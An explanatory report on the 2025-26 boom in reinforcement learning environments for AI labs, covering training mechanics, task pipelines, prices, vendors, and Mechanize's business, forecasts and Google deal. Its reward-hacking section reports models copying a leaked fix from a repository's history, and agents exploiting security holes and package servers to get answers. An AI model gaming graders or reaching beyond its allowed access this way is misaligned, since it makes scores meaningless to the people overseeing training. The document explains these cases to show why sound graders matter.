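# The 2025 boom in reinforcement learning environments and Mechanize's place in it

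## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and why did AI labs start buying them?

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting, such as a code repository or a copy of an office application, in which an AI model can act and a program can score the result. AI labs, the companies that build large language models, use these environments to train their models on practical work such as fixing bugs, filling in spreadsheets and finding things on websites. In 2025 the labs began buying environments in large numbers from outside suppliers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the number of young companies selling them at more than 35. One of them, Mechanize, sells software engineering environments and has predicted that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

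Reinforcement learning (RL) environments are used late in a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training comes later, and RL is the part of it in which the model learns from its own scored attempts. RL is much older than language models. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) notes that it was used in the systems that mastered chess and Go.

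### How a model learns from its attempts

Training starts with a prompt, such as a bug report and an instruction to fix the bug. The model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, in which it reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits its work. The training software has the model do this several times from the same starting point, and the number of rollouts per task is the group size. The rollouts differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. A grader then gives each rollout a score, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. The updated model moves on to the next batch of tasks.

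Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but the model must reach one by itself at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. Many of buyers' requirements for tasks follow from this.

### Environments, tasks and graders

Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at labs and environment startups for the research organisation Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the context that determines what those actions do. A task is one objective inside the environment and consists of a prompt and a grader.

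One example is a code repository with failing tests. The environment is a copy of a software project from one moment in its history, with an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running the code. The prompt describes a bug. The grader runs the project's unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Some fail at the start because of the bug, and an attempt succeeds if those tests pass and the others still do.

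A cloned spreadsheet application has the same parts, but the environment takes more engineering work because it must imitate Excel and respond realistically to what the model does. One task might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region from a raw dataset, with a grader that compares the output against a reference solution. A single clone can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, since setting up another repository takes little work. Developers can also combine clones. Kourabi and Patel describe linking a workplace chat program, a browser and a code editor, so that the model can receive a message changing the request halfway through the job.

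Where no exact check exists, a second language model can grade the attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. People in the trade use these terms loosely. Some use "environment" for a single software container with one task in it, others for a whole collection. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses "task" for the problem, environment and verification system together. Counts of environments from different companies are therefore hard to compare.

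Labs also use environments as benchmarks, to measure a model without training it, and as a source of examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate successful rollouts. RL is the most common use. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 to 20 times. Supervised training needs only one good rollout per task, rather than a group to compare, and one founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer it because large-scale RL is hard to run. Labs also use successful rollouts in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected data. Suppliers often cannot tell how a customer is using their product.

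### Why a task must be neither too easy nor too hard

A common algorithm for RL on language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each rollout against the others in its group. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the calculation in a simple form. The "advantage" of a rollout is its own score minus the average score of the group:

advantage = score − group average

A positive advantage makes the choices in that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. For a group of eight rollouts with scores of 1 or 0, the numbers come out like this:

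| Rollouts that pass | Group average | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model's weights. Even if the model solved the task all eight times, it learns nothing from those attempts because the group contains no worse attempt to compare them with.

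*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dealt with this by sampling extra prompts and discarding every group in which all rollouts passed or all failed. Adding this filter to a system that already had several other improvements raised its score on a competition mathematics exam from 42 to 50. The discarded rollouts still cost money to generate. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a run with the same filter that used 1,568 prompts at each step and 16 rollouts for each prompt. That makes about 25,000 rollouts per step, averaging more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) each. RL for the larger of the paper's two models cost $2.6 million, and generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of that.

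Buyers therefore specify pass rates. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum of around 2–3%, or a somewhat looser minimum of one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is only 28% in 16 rollouts, but 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. If the pass rate is much below 2%, a lab has to run a great many attempts before it gets a success to reinforce.

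A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible, and the way to rule that out is to have a person solve it blind. DeepSeek similarly filtered the office-style and planning tasks that its software generated for DeepSeek-V3.2, keeping only those the model solved at least once in 100 tries. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

One interviewee suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would still almost always include a failure, so the model could still learn from the task, but the lab would rather use its compute on something harder. Some buyers also want a portion of tasks that the model passes 0% of the time, because they expect these to become learnable as the model improves.

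### Where coding tasks come from

Coding tasks are the best documented, because several research groups have published their methods and data. These groups build tasks from GitHub, the site where developers store and discuss code. An "issue" there is typically a bug report, and a "pull request" is a proposed change to the code. A pull request that fixes an issue and adds tests contains most of what a task needs. The issue serves as the prompt, the tests as the grader, and the code from before the fix as the environment.

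In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the conversion. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it and it resolved a single issue, added or changed tests, and touched between 1 and 15 files. (Kourabi and Patel describe this last rule as requiring more than one file, which is stricter than the original.) About 153,400 candidates remained, and the researchers split each into the fix and the tests.

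The next obstacle was getting thousands of other people's projects to run. A language model read each project's documentation and configuration files and wrote an installation recipe that the pipeline could run automatically. The model wrote up to three candidate recipes per task, and when one failed, it read the error log and tried to fix the recipe. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

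The pipeline then ran the tests before and after applying the developers' own fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and no passing test broke. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests.

These checks show that the tests can distinguish the buggy code from the official fix, but not whether the tests would accept a different correct fix or reject a wrong one. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the tests are sound, but its predictions are weak evidence about this most important part of the task. The model was right 67% of the time on examples where always guessing the more common answer would have been right 56% of the time.

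Searching more widely yields fewer extra tasks than one might expect. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor dataset, started from 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Most pull requests had no tests, and most of those with tests had no linked issue. The researchers also released over 120,000 tasks in which a model wrote the problem description from the pull request. In a sample of 509 such descriptions, 23% revealed some detail of the solution.

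*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the procedure by getting a project running first and then adding bugs. A language model created some bugs by inserting an error into a working function or by rewriting the function incorrectly from its description. Others came from mechanical edits, such as deleting a loop, or from undoing an old pull request. The researchers also combined several bugs into one harder task. They kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail, and a language model then wrote a bug report to serve as the prompt. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's labour, although the $1,360 covered written reports for only about 10,000 of the bugs.

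Some types of cheap bugs are more useful for training than others. When Yang and colleagues trained small models on solutions to each type, bugs that a language model had inserted on request gave the worst result, 5.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 real bug fixes. The other types they compared gave between 8.6% and 9.2%. Their main experiment used supervised training on good rollouts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 5,016 successful rollouts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which brought it to 40.2% on the same test, then the best score for a model with openly available weights.

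Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve, because a task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that four of the smaller 2026 models solved between 70% and 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Training tasks of that difficulty would now mostly produce groups of attempts that all pass. To make harder tasks, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 13,407 real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learned to introduce the sort of bugs that programmers make. The same four models solved only 17% to 37% of the tasks from the stronger version of this method.

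Labs have meanwhile automated more of the work. In the pipeline behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one AI agent picks a starting point in a project and designs the task, and another builds the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several more agents then attempt the task. An inspector reviews their rollouts for flaws, and a repair agent fixes whatever the inspector finds.

### Reward hacking

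Such an inspector looks for, among other flaws, openings for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader without doing the task. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an example in which a model had to fix a bug in Django, a widely used tool for building websites. The environment still contained the project's saved history, including the developers' own later fix. The model used a standard command to display that fix, changed the function accordingly and checked the result. This happened during an evaluation, but the researchers found the same kind of behaviour in training rollouts. In response, they deleted the revealing history and stray copies of the code, and protected the test files from edits.

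The table of advantages shows how such a shortcut affects training. Suppose one rollout in eight copies the answer while the other seven try honestly and fail. The copied solution gets +0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125, so the update pushes the model towards looking for leaked answers and away from debugging. A hackable task is worse than an impossible one, which only wastes compute, because it trains the wrong skill, and does so more effectively as the model gets better at finding the loophole. Difficulty, realism and variety are therefore worth paying for only once the score is reliable. This is why a researcher quoted by Barber and Denain called robustness against hacking "the minimum", and another said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

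Graders can also reward wrong answers when their tests are too lax, even if the model isn't trying to trick them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 rollouts from the training data for Yang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model. In 19.4% of them, the solution passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the bug report described. Asking a language model to write better tests does not easily fix this, since 61.9% of the repair tests written this way in the same audit failed on the correct solution.

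Barber and Denain say that models have become less prone to reward hacking, but it was still the concern their interviewees raised most consistently. DeepSeek's engineers frequently saw attempts at it while training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some agents exploited recently disclosed security holes in the underlying system, and others got answers through the servers that supply software packages.

### Why demand rose

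The interest in environments goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12%. Performance kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for RL, and the company noted that the limits on scaling this method differed substantially from those on pretraining. RL thus gave labs a second way, besides pretraining, to improve models with more computing power, at least on problems with checkable answers.

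Other labs followed. By December 2025 DeepSeek was spending more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining, and it trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks and about 50,000 search tasks. Using more compute for RL requires more tasks, and Kourabi and Patel stress that nobody had yet assembled a corpus for RL equivalent to the internet, which pretraining could draw on. A web page can be used as training text almost unchanged, but an RL task needs working software, a clear prompt, a sound grader and a pass rate in the right range for the current model. Badertdinov and colleagues named the scarcity of such tasks as a constraint on RL for software engineering, even though that field has the richest public record to draw from.

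Mathematics came first because a problem with a known answer barely needs an environment. Code came next, with tasks drawn from GitHub. Office work has no comparable public archive of tasks with automatic checks, so someone has to copy the applications, fill them with plausible data and write each task. Much of this is routine software engineering and slow for a lab to do itself, which is why, according to Kourabi and Patel, the labs gave so much of it to outside firms.

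## Who buys and sells environments, and where does Mechanize fit?

In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain also say "discussed", which matters because companies discuss many budgets that they never spend. Other outlets were less careful. On 17 September, *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) already called it a "reported plan" to allocate the money.

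Anthropic's actual spending seems to have been much lower, at least at first. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at tens of millions of dollars a year across vendors of environments for coding and computer use (operating ordinary software through its screens). Wing expected the total to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if spending started at $90 million, fivefold growth would bring it to $450 million, less than half the sum Anthropic had discussed. Wing, a venture capital firm, doesn't explain how it made its estimate. But investors in startups usually have reason to make a young market look large, so Wing had no obvious reason to guess low.

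The two figures may also cover different things, because press totals sometimes include payments to human experts. ForkLog's *Office AI*, which retells The Information's reporting, says OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments combined in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Labs spend far more on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. On these numbers, OpenAI's 2025 budget for experts and environments was about a tenth of its research and development compute budget.

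### What environments cost

The best price information comes from Barber and Denain's interviews, apart from the figure for website clones, which comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| What the lab buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| A clone of a website | about $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract with one vendor | often six or seven figures per quarter |
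| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

Website clones are cheap because vendors hire overseas developers to copy only the visible parts of sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a user's behalf. At $20,000 each, 300 clones would cost $6 million, a small fraction of a billion-dollar budget. The $300,000 figure for Slack, a workplace chat program, comes from a single interviewee.

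A lab buys a clone once and can reuse it for later models. Its tasks stop being useful sooner as models improve, so even a good clone needs a supply of new tasks.

Labs also pay for the compute used in RL training on each task. Mechanize has estimated this at about $2,400 per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A lab that saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task may waste several times that amount in training.

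Two founders of environment startups independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive contract pays four to five times as much as an ordinary one. Most specialist startups have at most three customers, according to Kourabi and Patel, which helps explain why so many of them sell on exclusive terms.

These prices also allow a rough check on the totals. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. If twelve of them each had a contract worth $1 million a quarter, Anthropic would pay $48 million a year, which fits Wing's estimate. To spend $1 billion a year, it would need to pay each of the twelve about $21 million a quarter, well above the usual range. Anthropic could still reach that total by buying heavily from the large data-labelling companies, but small startups could hardly have absorbed that much in 2025.

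### The buyers

Much of what is known about individual buyers comes from Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis and mark many of their statements as belief. They describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that is often a new environment company's first customer and may also advise it on building environments. They think Anthropic probably wants many competing vendors so that environments become a commodity and prices fall. Venture capital also helps keep prices down, since investors who cover a vendor's losses in effect pay part of Anthropic's bill. The drawback is having to manage so many vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic therefore requires vendors in most domains to use particular sandbox frameworks, which run environments in isolation, and that it has built a platform for dealing with vendors.

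They believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, because it is training models for many purposes. But Wing names Anthropic as the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments. Both could be right, since OpenAI's total includes other kinds of data, such as solutions and grading rubrics that hired experts write.

Researchers on separate teams at Google DeepMind buy environments for their own programmes. They have mostly wanted environments for coding and computer use, especially tasks that involve machine learning. Google has an advantage in office work because it owns Sheets, Docs and Gmail and doesn't need to clone them. It can also see how hundreds of millions of people use them, although Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow any use of that information for training. They think Google was behind other labs in RL. They estimate that post-training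 for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining, and that the amount for Gemini 3 was larger but still small compared with its rivals'.

Demand also comes from outside the large American labs. Kourabi and Patel think the data-labelling company Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper local suppliers. Wing found that Glean, Notion and Cursor, which sell workplace software and coding tools, were running pilots or building environments themselves. A speaker from Mercor, another data company, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the legal AI company Harvey and the coding-agent company Cognition buy its agent training data. But Wing expects the leading labs to supply most of the revenue at first, as makers of self-driving cars once did for data-labelling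 firms.

### The sellers

Kourabi and Patel report that at the start of 2026, almost all of the specialist startups had fewer than 20 employees and had raised only early (seed) funding. They also report wide differences in quality. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain about vendors that use AI to "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful".

The data-labelling companies are much larger. They grew by hiring people to write and grade training examples, and they now sell environments too. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Çelebi, though Kourabi and Patel believe its annual rate is closer to $1 billion. It has set up an internal organisation to build environments. Mercor builds environments for coding, healthcare and law. Turing has made more than 1,000 environments, according to ForkLog, including copies of Airbnb and the customer-service program Zendesk.

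These companies mainly offer labour. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. The people are expensive. According to ForkLog, about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, which supplies experts to OpenAI among others, earned more than $90 an hour, and nearly 10% earned more than $120. Founders and researchers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than checking their work, including whether they have secretly used a language model.

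A supplier can lose this business quickly. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024 and sold to all the major labs. In 2025 Meta invested $14 billion in the company and hired part of its leadership. Several other labs then mostly stopped buying from Scale. Kourabi and Patel explain that the labs did not want Meta to learn which data they were asking for.

Prime Intellect runs an open hub where developers can share environments, and it makes money by selling the computing power to run them. Its intended customers are smaller developers who cannot afford exclusive contracts.

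Companies that own popular software could also become suppliers, since they know their own products better than anyone who clones them. Anthropic partners with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably often help create environments or tasks, but do not know the details.

### Mechanize's business

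Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize on 17 April. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded and which later published Barber and Denain's interviews. They wanted to produce the environments, benchmarks and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy". They expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs, and measured the potential market by the world's wages, around $60 trillion a year. They argued that the models of the time were too unreliable, and too poor at carrying out long plans, to do those jobs, and they meant to fix this by training models in simulated workplaces.

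Mechanize's backers included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, co-founder Matthew Barnett estimates that automating all computer work could take 10 to 20 years, while fellow founders Besiroglu and Ege Erdil say 20 to 30. Barnett also argues that the gain in society's overall wealth would outweigh the harm from lost jobs.

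Mechanize's business, selling software engineering environments to labs, is much narrower than its goal. The founders started with software because the work divides into separate tasks, many of which existing tools can already partly handle. By September 2025, Çelebi reports, Mechanize was concentrating on a small number of highly realistic environments, offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000, and reportedly working with Anthropic. The advertisement for its *Junior Software Engineer* position asks for Python and up to two years of experience, but explicitly doesn't require knowledge of machine learning.

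According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, one Mechanize engineer takes each task from the first idea to the finished grader in about a week. Most of that time goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

This is an expensive way to make tasks. An engineer on $500,000 a year costs about $10,000 a week in salary alone, while most tasks on the market sell for $200 to $2,000. A task from such an engineer would have to sell for close to the rare $20,000 price, or sell to several labs. Most of Mechanize's engineers presumably earn less than the maximum, but even a $150,000 salary is about $3,000 a week. The business makes sense only if labs will pay well above the usual price for tasks they can trust.

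In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million, according to PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*. That valuation includes the new investment, so the investors received about 1.8% of the company. The price of so small a stake is weak evidence of what the whole company was worth. Still, a company that needs only $9.1 million is probably either earning good money from customers or spending very little.

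### The deal with Google

A much larger offer followed within months. On 5 August 2026, Business Insider reported, citing four people familiar with the discussions, that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to help evaluate and develop its models, and receive a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology. Mechanize would remain a separate company. Both companies declined to comment, and the terms could still change.

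The $1.5 billion was the value of the whole arrangement under discussion. The Next Web points out that it could have been split among licence fees, salaries, founders and investors, so it should not be read as a purchase price or a new valuation of Mechanize.

Google had a clear motive for the deal, since people in the industry generally considered its coding agents inferior to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). It had made the same type of deal in July 2025, when it hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and took a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology for a reported $2.4 billion. Such deals let a large company acquire a team without the antitrust review that a full takeover would attract. The Next Web argues that the Mechanize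 licence would cover finished work, while the people Google hired could keep producing more as models improved.

IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the deal had gone through by September. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved too. Mechanize had about 35 people before the deal, so roughly a third of the company moved. The new arrivals work mainly on midtraining. Mechanize has a new chief executive, Guive Assadi, and is expected to continue its other business.

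The price Google paid is unclear. IT之家 says the financial terms are public, but the only figure it gives is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks.

Because the licence is non-exclusive, Mechanize can go on selling to Google's competitors, but they may not want to buy. Engineers who know what other labs ordered may now be working at DeepMind. A lab that left Scale to keep its training priorities from Meta would have some reason to worry about this too, although the parallel is imperfect because Google does not own Mechanize.

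### The rest of the market in 2026

Other specialists also attracted investors and buyers. Palazzolo (2026) reported in April that Fleet, a two-year-old startup that copies popular applications, had reached a $750 million valuation, 50% higher than Mechanize's that month.

Deeptune, a New York startup that builds what it calls "training gyms" for AI agents, raised $43 million in March. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A to build 'training gyms'*). Less than four months later, Mercor bought the company for an undisclosed sum. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had invested his own money in the March round, and he said that a future purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The two businesses complement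 each other because Mercor has access to many experts who can write tasks, and Deeptune has the engineers to build the software in which those tasks take place.

The labs may be the vendors' most serious competitors. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, as labs built up their own data teams. A lab that makes its own environments avoids paying the vendor's profit margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In some fields, above all AI research, its staff also know the work better than any contractor would. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house human data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI has hired its own tutors for its models since it launched.

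## Has the market borne out Mechanize's predictions?

In two essays from the summer of 2025, Mechanize's founders predicted that RL would need thousands of varied environments, that much of the material would come from existing software, and that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Some tasks do sell for that much, but by early 2026 most sold for less. The evidence that training on varied environments makes models more generally capable is encouraging, though mainly for fairly simple tasks. The founders had a commercial interest in these forecasts, since Mechanize sells RL environments and both essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

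### The "GPT-3 moment"

Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a model and then trained it again for each task. GPT-3 could take on many tasks given a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that RL is still at the earlier stage. Labs train models on a small number of specialised environments, and the resulting skills break down outside them. The founders expect training across thousands of diverse environments to give RL the breadth that GPT-3 had.

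They measure the amount of training required in task-time, the time humans would need to do all the tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, learned from about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. To bring RL up to the scale of a frontier pretraining run, the founders consider 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. Compute and task-time are related roughly like this:

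compute = task-time × rollouts per task × passes through the tasks × compute per hour of task-time in one rollout

If the last three terms stay as they were for DeepSeek-R1, using a thousand times more compute requires a thousand times more task-time, so six years become 6,000. The founders think the right order of magnitude is 10,000 years, and they compare this with the total human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V. They admit they have little data on how those three terms will change. Doubling the rollouts per task, for example, would halve the task-time needed to use the same compute.

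### Replication training

Writing thousands of years' worth of tasks from scratch would be impractical, so Barnett and colleagues propose taking most of them from existing software. In replication training, a model receives a detailed specification of a program and must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The grader compares the copy's behaviour with the original's. The first targets would be small command-line tools, such as encryption programs, followed by websites, professional software and games.

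The founders see several advantages in this. Software is abundant on the internet, as text was for pretraining, and the original program defines correct behavior. The tasks can also be long enough to take a human months. To succeed, a model has to follow instructions precisely, notice its own mistakes and keep going when something fails, all of which the models of 2025 did badly.

The founders also admit that replication training has limits. Thorough tests take a lot of engineering work to write. Programmers rarely copy software exactly in their everyday work, although they do when they move it to a new system. The founders also doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of labour, because a model could build complex software from a precise design and still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

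### What a task should cost

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, work out a sensible price for a task from the cost of training on it. In August 2025 the rollouts they saw on frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they expected 500,000 within a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the rate customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and assumed 64 rollouts per task:

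500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480

Labs reuse tasks across research and production runs, and five uses cost the $2,400 in compute mentioned earlier. Because a badly made task wastes that money, the founders predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected labs to move away from software-generated tasks and those that low-paid contractors produce in bulk.

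One objection is that $15 is a retail price, well above what the computing costs a lab. The founders reply that a lab training on its chips gives up the chance to sell tokens from them. That is right only if customers would buy every token the lab could produce at that price; otherwise, the true cost is lower.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with the direction of the forecast but thought it might be at least ten times too high for the average environment. He put the compute for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. The founders' 320 rollouts (64, five times over) fall within his range, so the disagreement is about their $7.50 per rollout. Greenblatt expected many tasks to be shorter, and he thought retail prices could easily be three times the real cost. He also expected labs to spend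 only about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they can buy chips faster than they can find good tasks. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that his compute estimate was 10 to 100 times too low.

Published rollouts from 2026 suggest that both sides may be right about different tasks. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, rollouts on office tasks averaged about 76,000 tokens. The Xiaomi training run described earlier used 16 rollouts per task, at a little over 100,000 tokens each. Even at $15 per million tokens, each pass costs only about $24 per task.

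Long programming tasks are far more expensive to run. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a job it estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Sixty-four rollouts on the toolkit would cost about $16,000, so a $20,000 price for such a task would be in proportion to the cost of running it.

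Prices so far have been closer to Greenblatt's view. Barber and Denain reported a usual range of $200 to $2,000, which fits the founders' estimate that paying much less than $500 was already wasteful in August 2025. But "a few thousand dollars" is above that range, while a tenth of that is near the bottom of it. The interviews were roughly halfway through the forecast year, so prices may have risen by August 2026. Google's deal with Mechanize that month suggests one lab highly valued people who can make such tasks, but it doesn't reveal a price per task.

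### The cost of 6,000 years of tasks

Neither essay puts a price on 6,000 years of task-time, but a rough estimate is possible. Six thousand years of non-stop work is about 53 million hours, or 6.6 million eight-hour tasks. At $200 to $2,000 per task, they would cost $1.3 billion to $13 billion. At $3,000, in line with the founders' forecast, they would cost almost $20 billion, about the same as OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2026.

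This makes it hard to accept the June essay's claim that, because compute accounts for most of a lab's costs, scaling up RL would add little to them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* prices chips at $2 an hour. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a typical rate for large training runs, then 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $830 million, or roughly $130 per eight-hour task. Generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so the real cost could be several times higher, but the tasks could still easily cost more than the compute. If labs should spend similar amounts on tasks and compute, as the August essay argues, these figures imply a price of a few hundred dollars per task.

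Longer tasks or automatic generation would change the total a great deal:

| Type of task | Tasks needed | Price of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, ordinary market price | 6.6 million | $200–$2,000 | $1.3–13 billion |
| 400 hours (ten working weeks), top market price | 131,000 | $20,000 | $2.6 billion |
| 10 minutes, generated by a model | 315 million | 5.7 cents | $18 million |

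Longer tasks save money only if their price rises more slowly than their length. They also take a lot of skilled labour to make. If each of the 131,000 tasks took one engineer a week, as Mechanize's tasks reportedly do, the 35 people the company had before the Google deal would need about 75 years to make them all.

The price in the last row comes from *Agent World Model* (2026), in which Wang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 invent 1,000 applications, such as online shops and travel sites, and write the database, tools, ten tasks and checking code for each. This cost about $57 per 100 applications. The ten-minute length is a guess based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 8.5 steps per task. Generating tasks at this price removes the budget problem, but 315 million short tasks would give a model no practice at work that takes weeks.

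### Volume or quality?

The two essays recommend different approaches. The June essay calls for a volume of tasks comparable to a pretraining corpus, drawn from existing software. The August essay favors a small number of tasks handmade by full-time experts, and warns that generated tasks are less varied and give weaker reward signals. Few labs could afford to follow both approaches at the prices the founders expected.

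Long replication tasks are the best way to reconcile them. The existing program makes the task difficult and defines the correct behaviour, so the engineer can concentrate on the grader. One good grader can then cover months of human work. In *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026), Mechanize describes its approach as "quality-first, quantity-second" and gives a public example.

In GBA Eval, a model has to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch in the Rust programming language. An emulator is a program that imitates hardware so that the original games can run on it. The model has 24 hours, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same pictures. Mechanize recorded sequences of button presses for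 real games. The grader plays them on both the model's emulator and Mesen2, a very accurate existing emulator, and compares every frame. Other tests check the sound and the imitation of the hardware. Epoch AI notes that the frame comparisons count most towards the overall score.

GPT-5.5 ranked first with 53% on CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval*, which listed results for ten models as of June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49%, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored 44%, and GPT-5.4 scored 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 7%, and the other four scored 0% or 1%. The list does not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.0.

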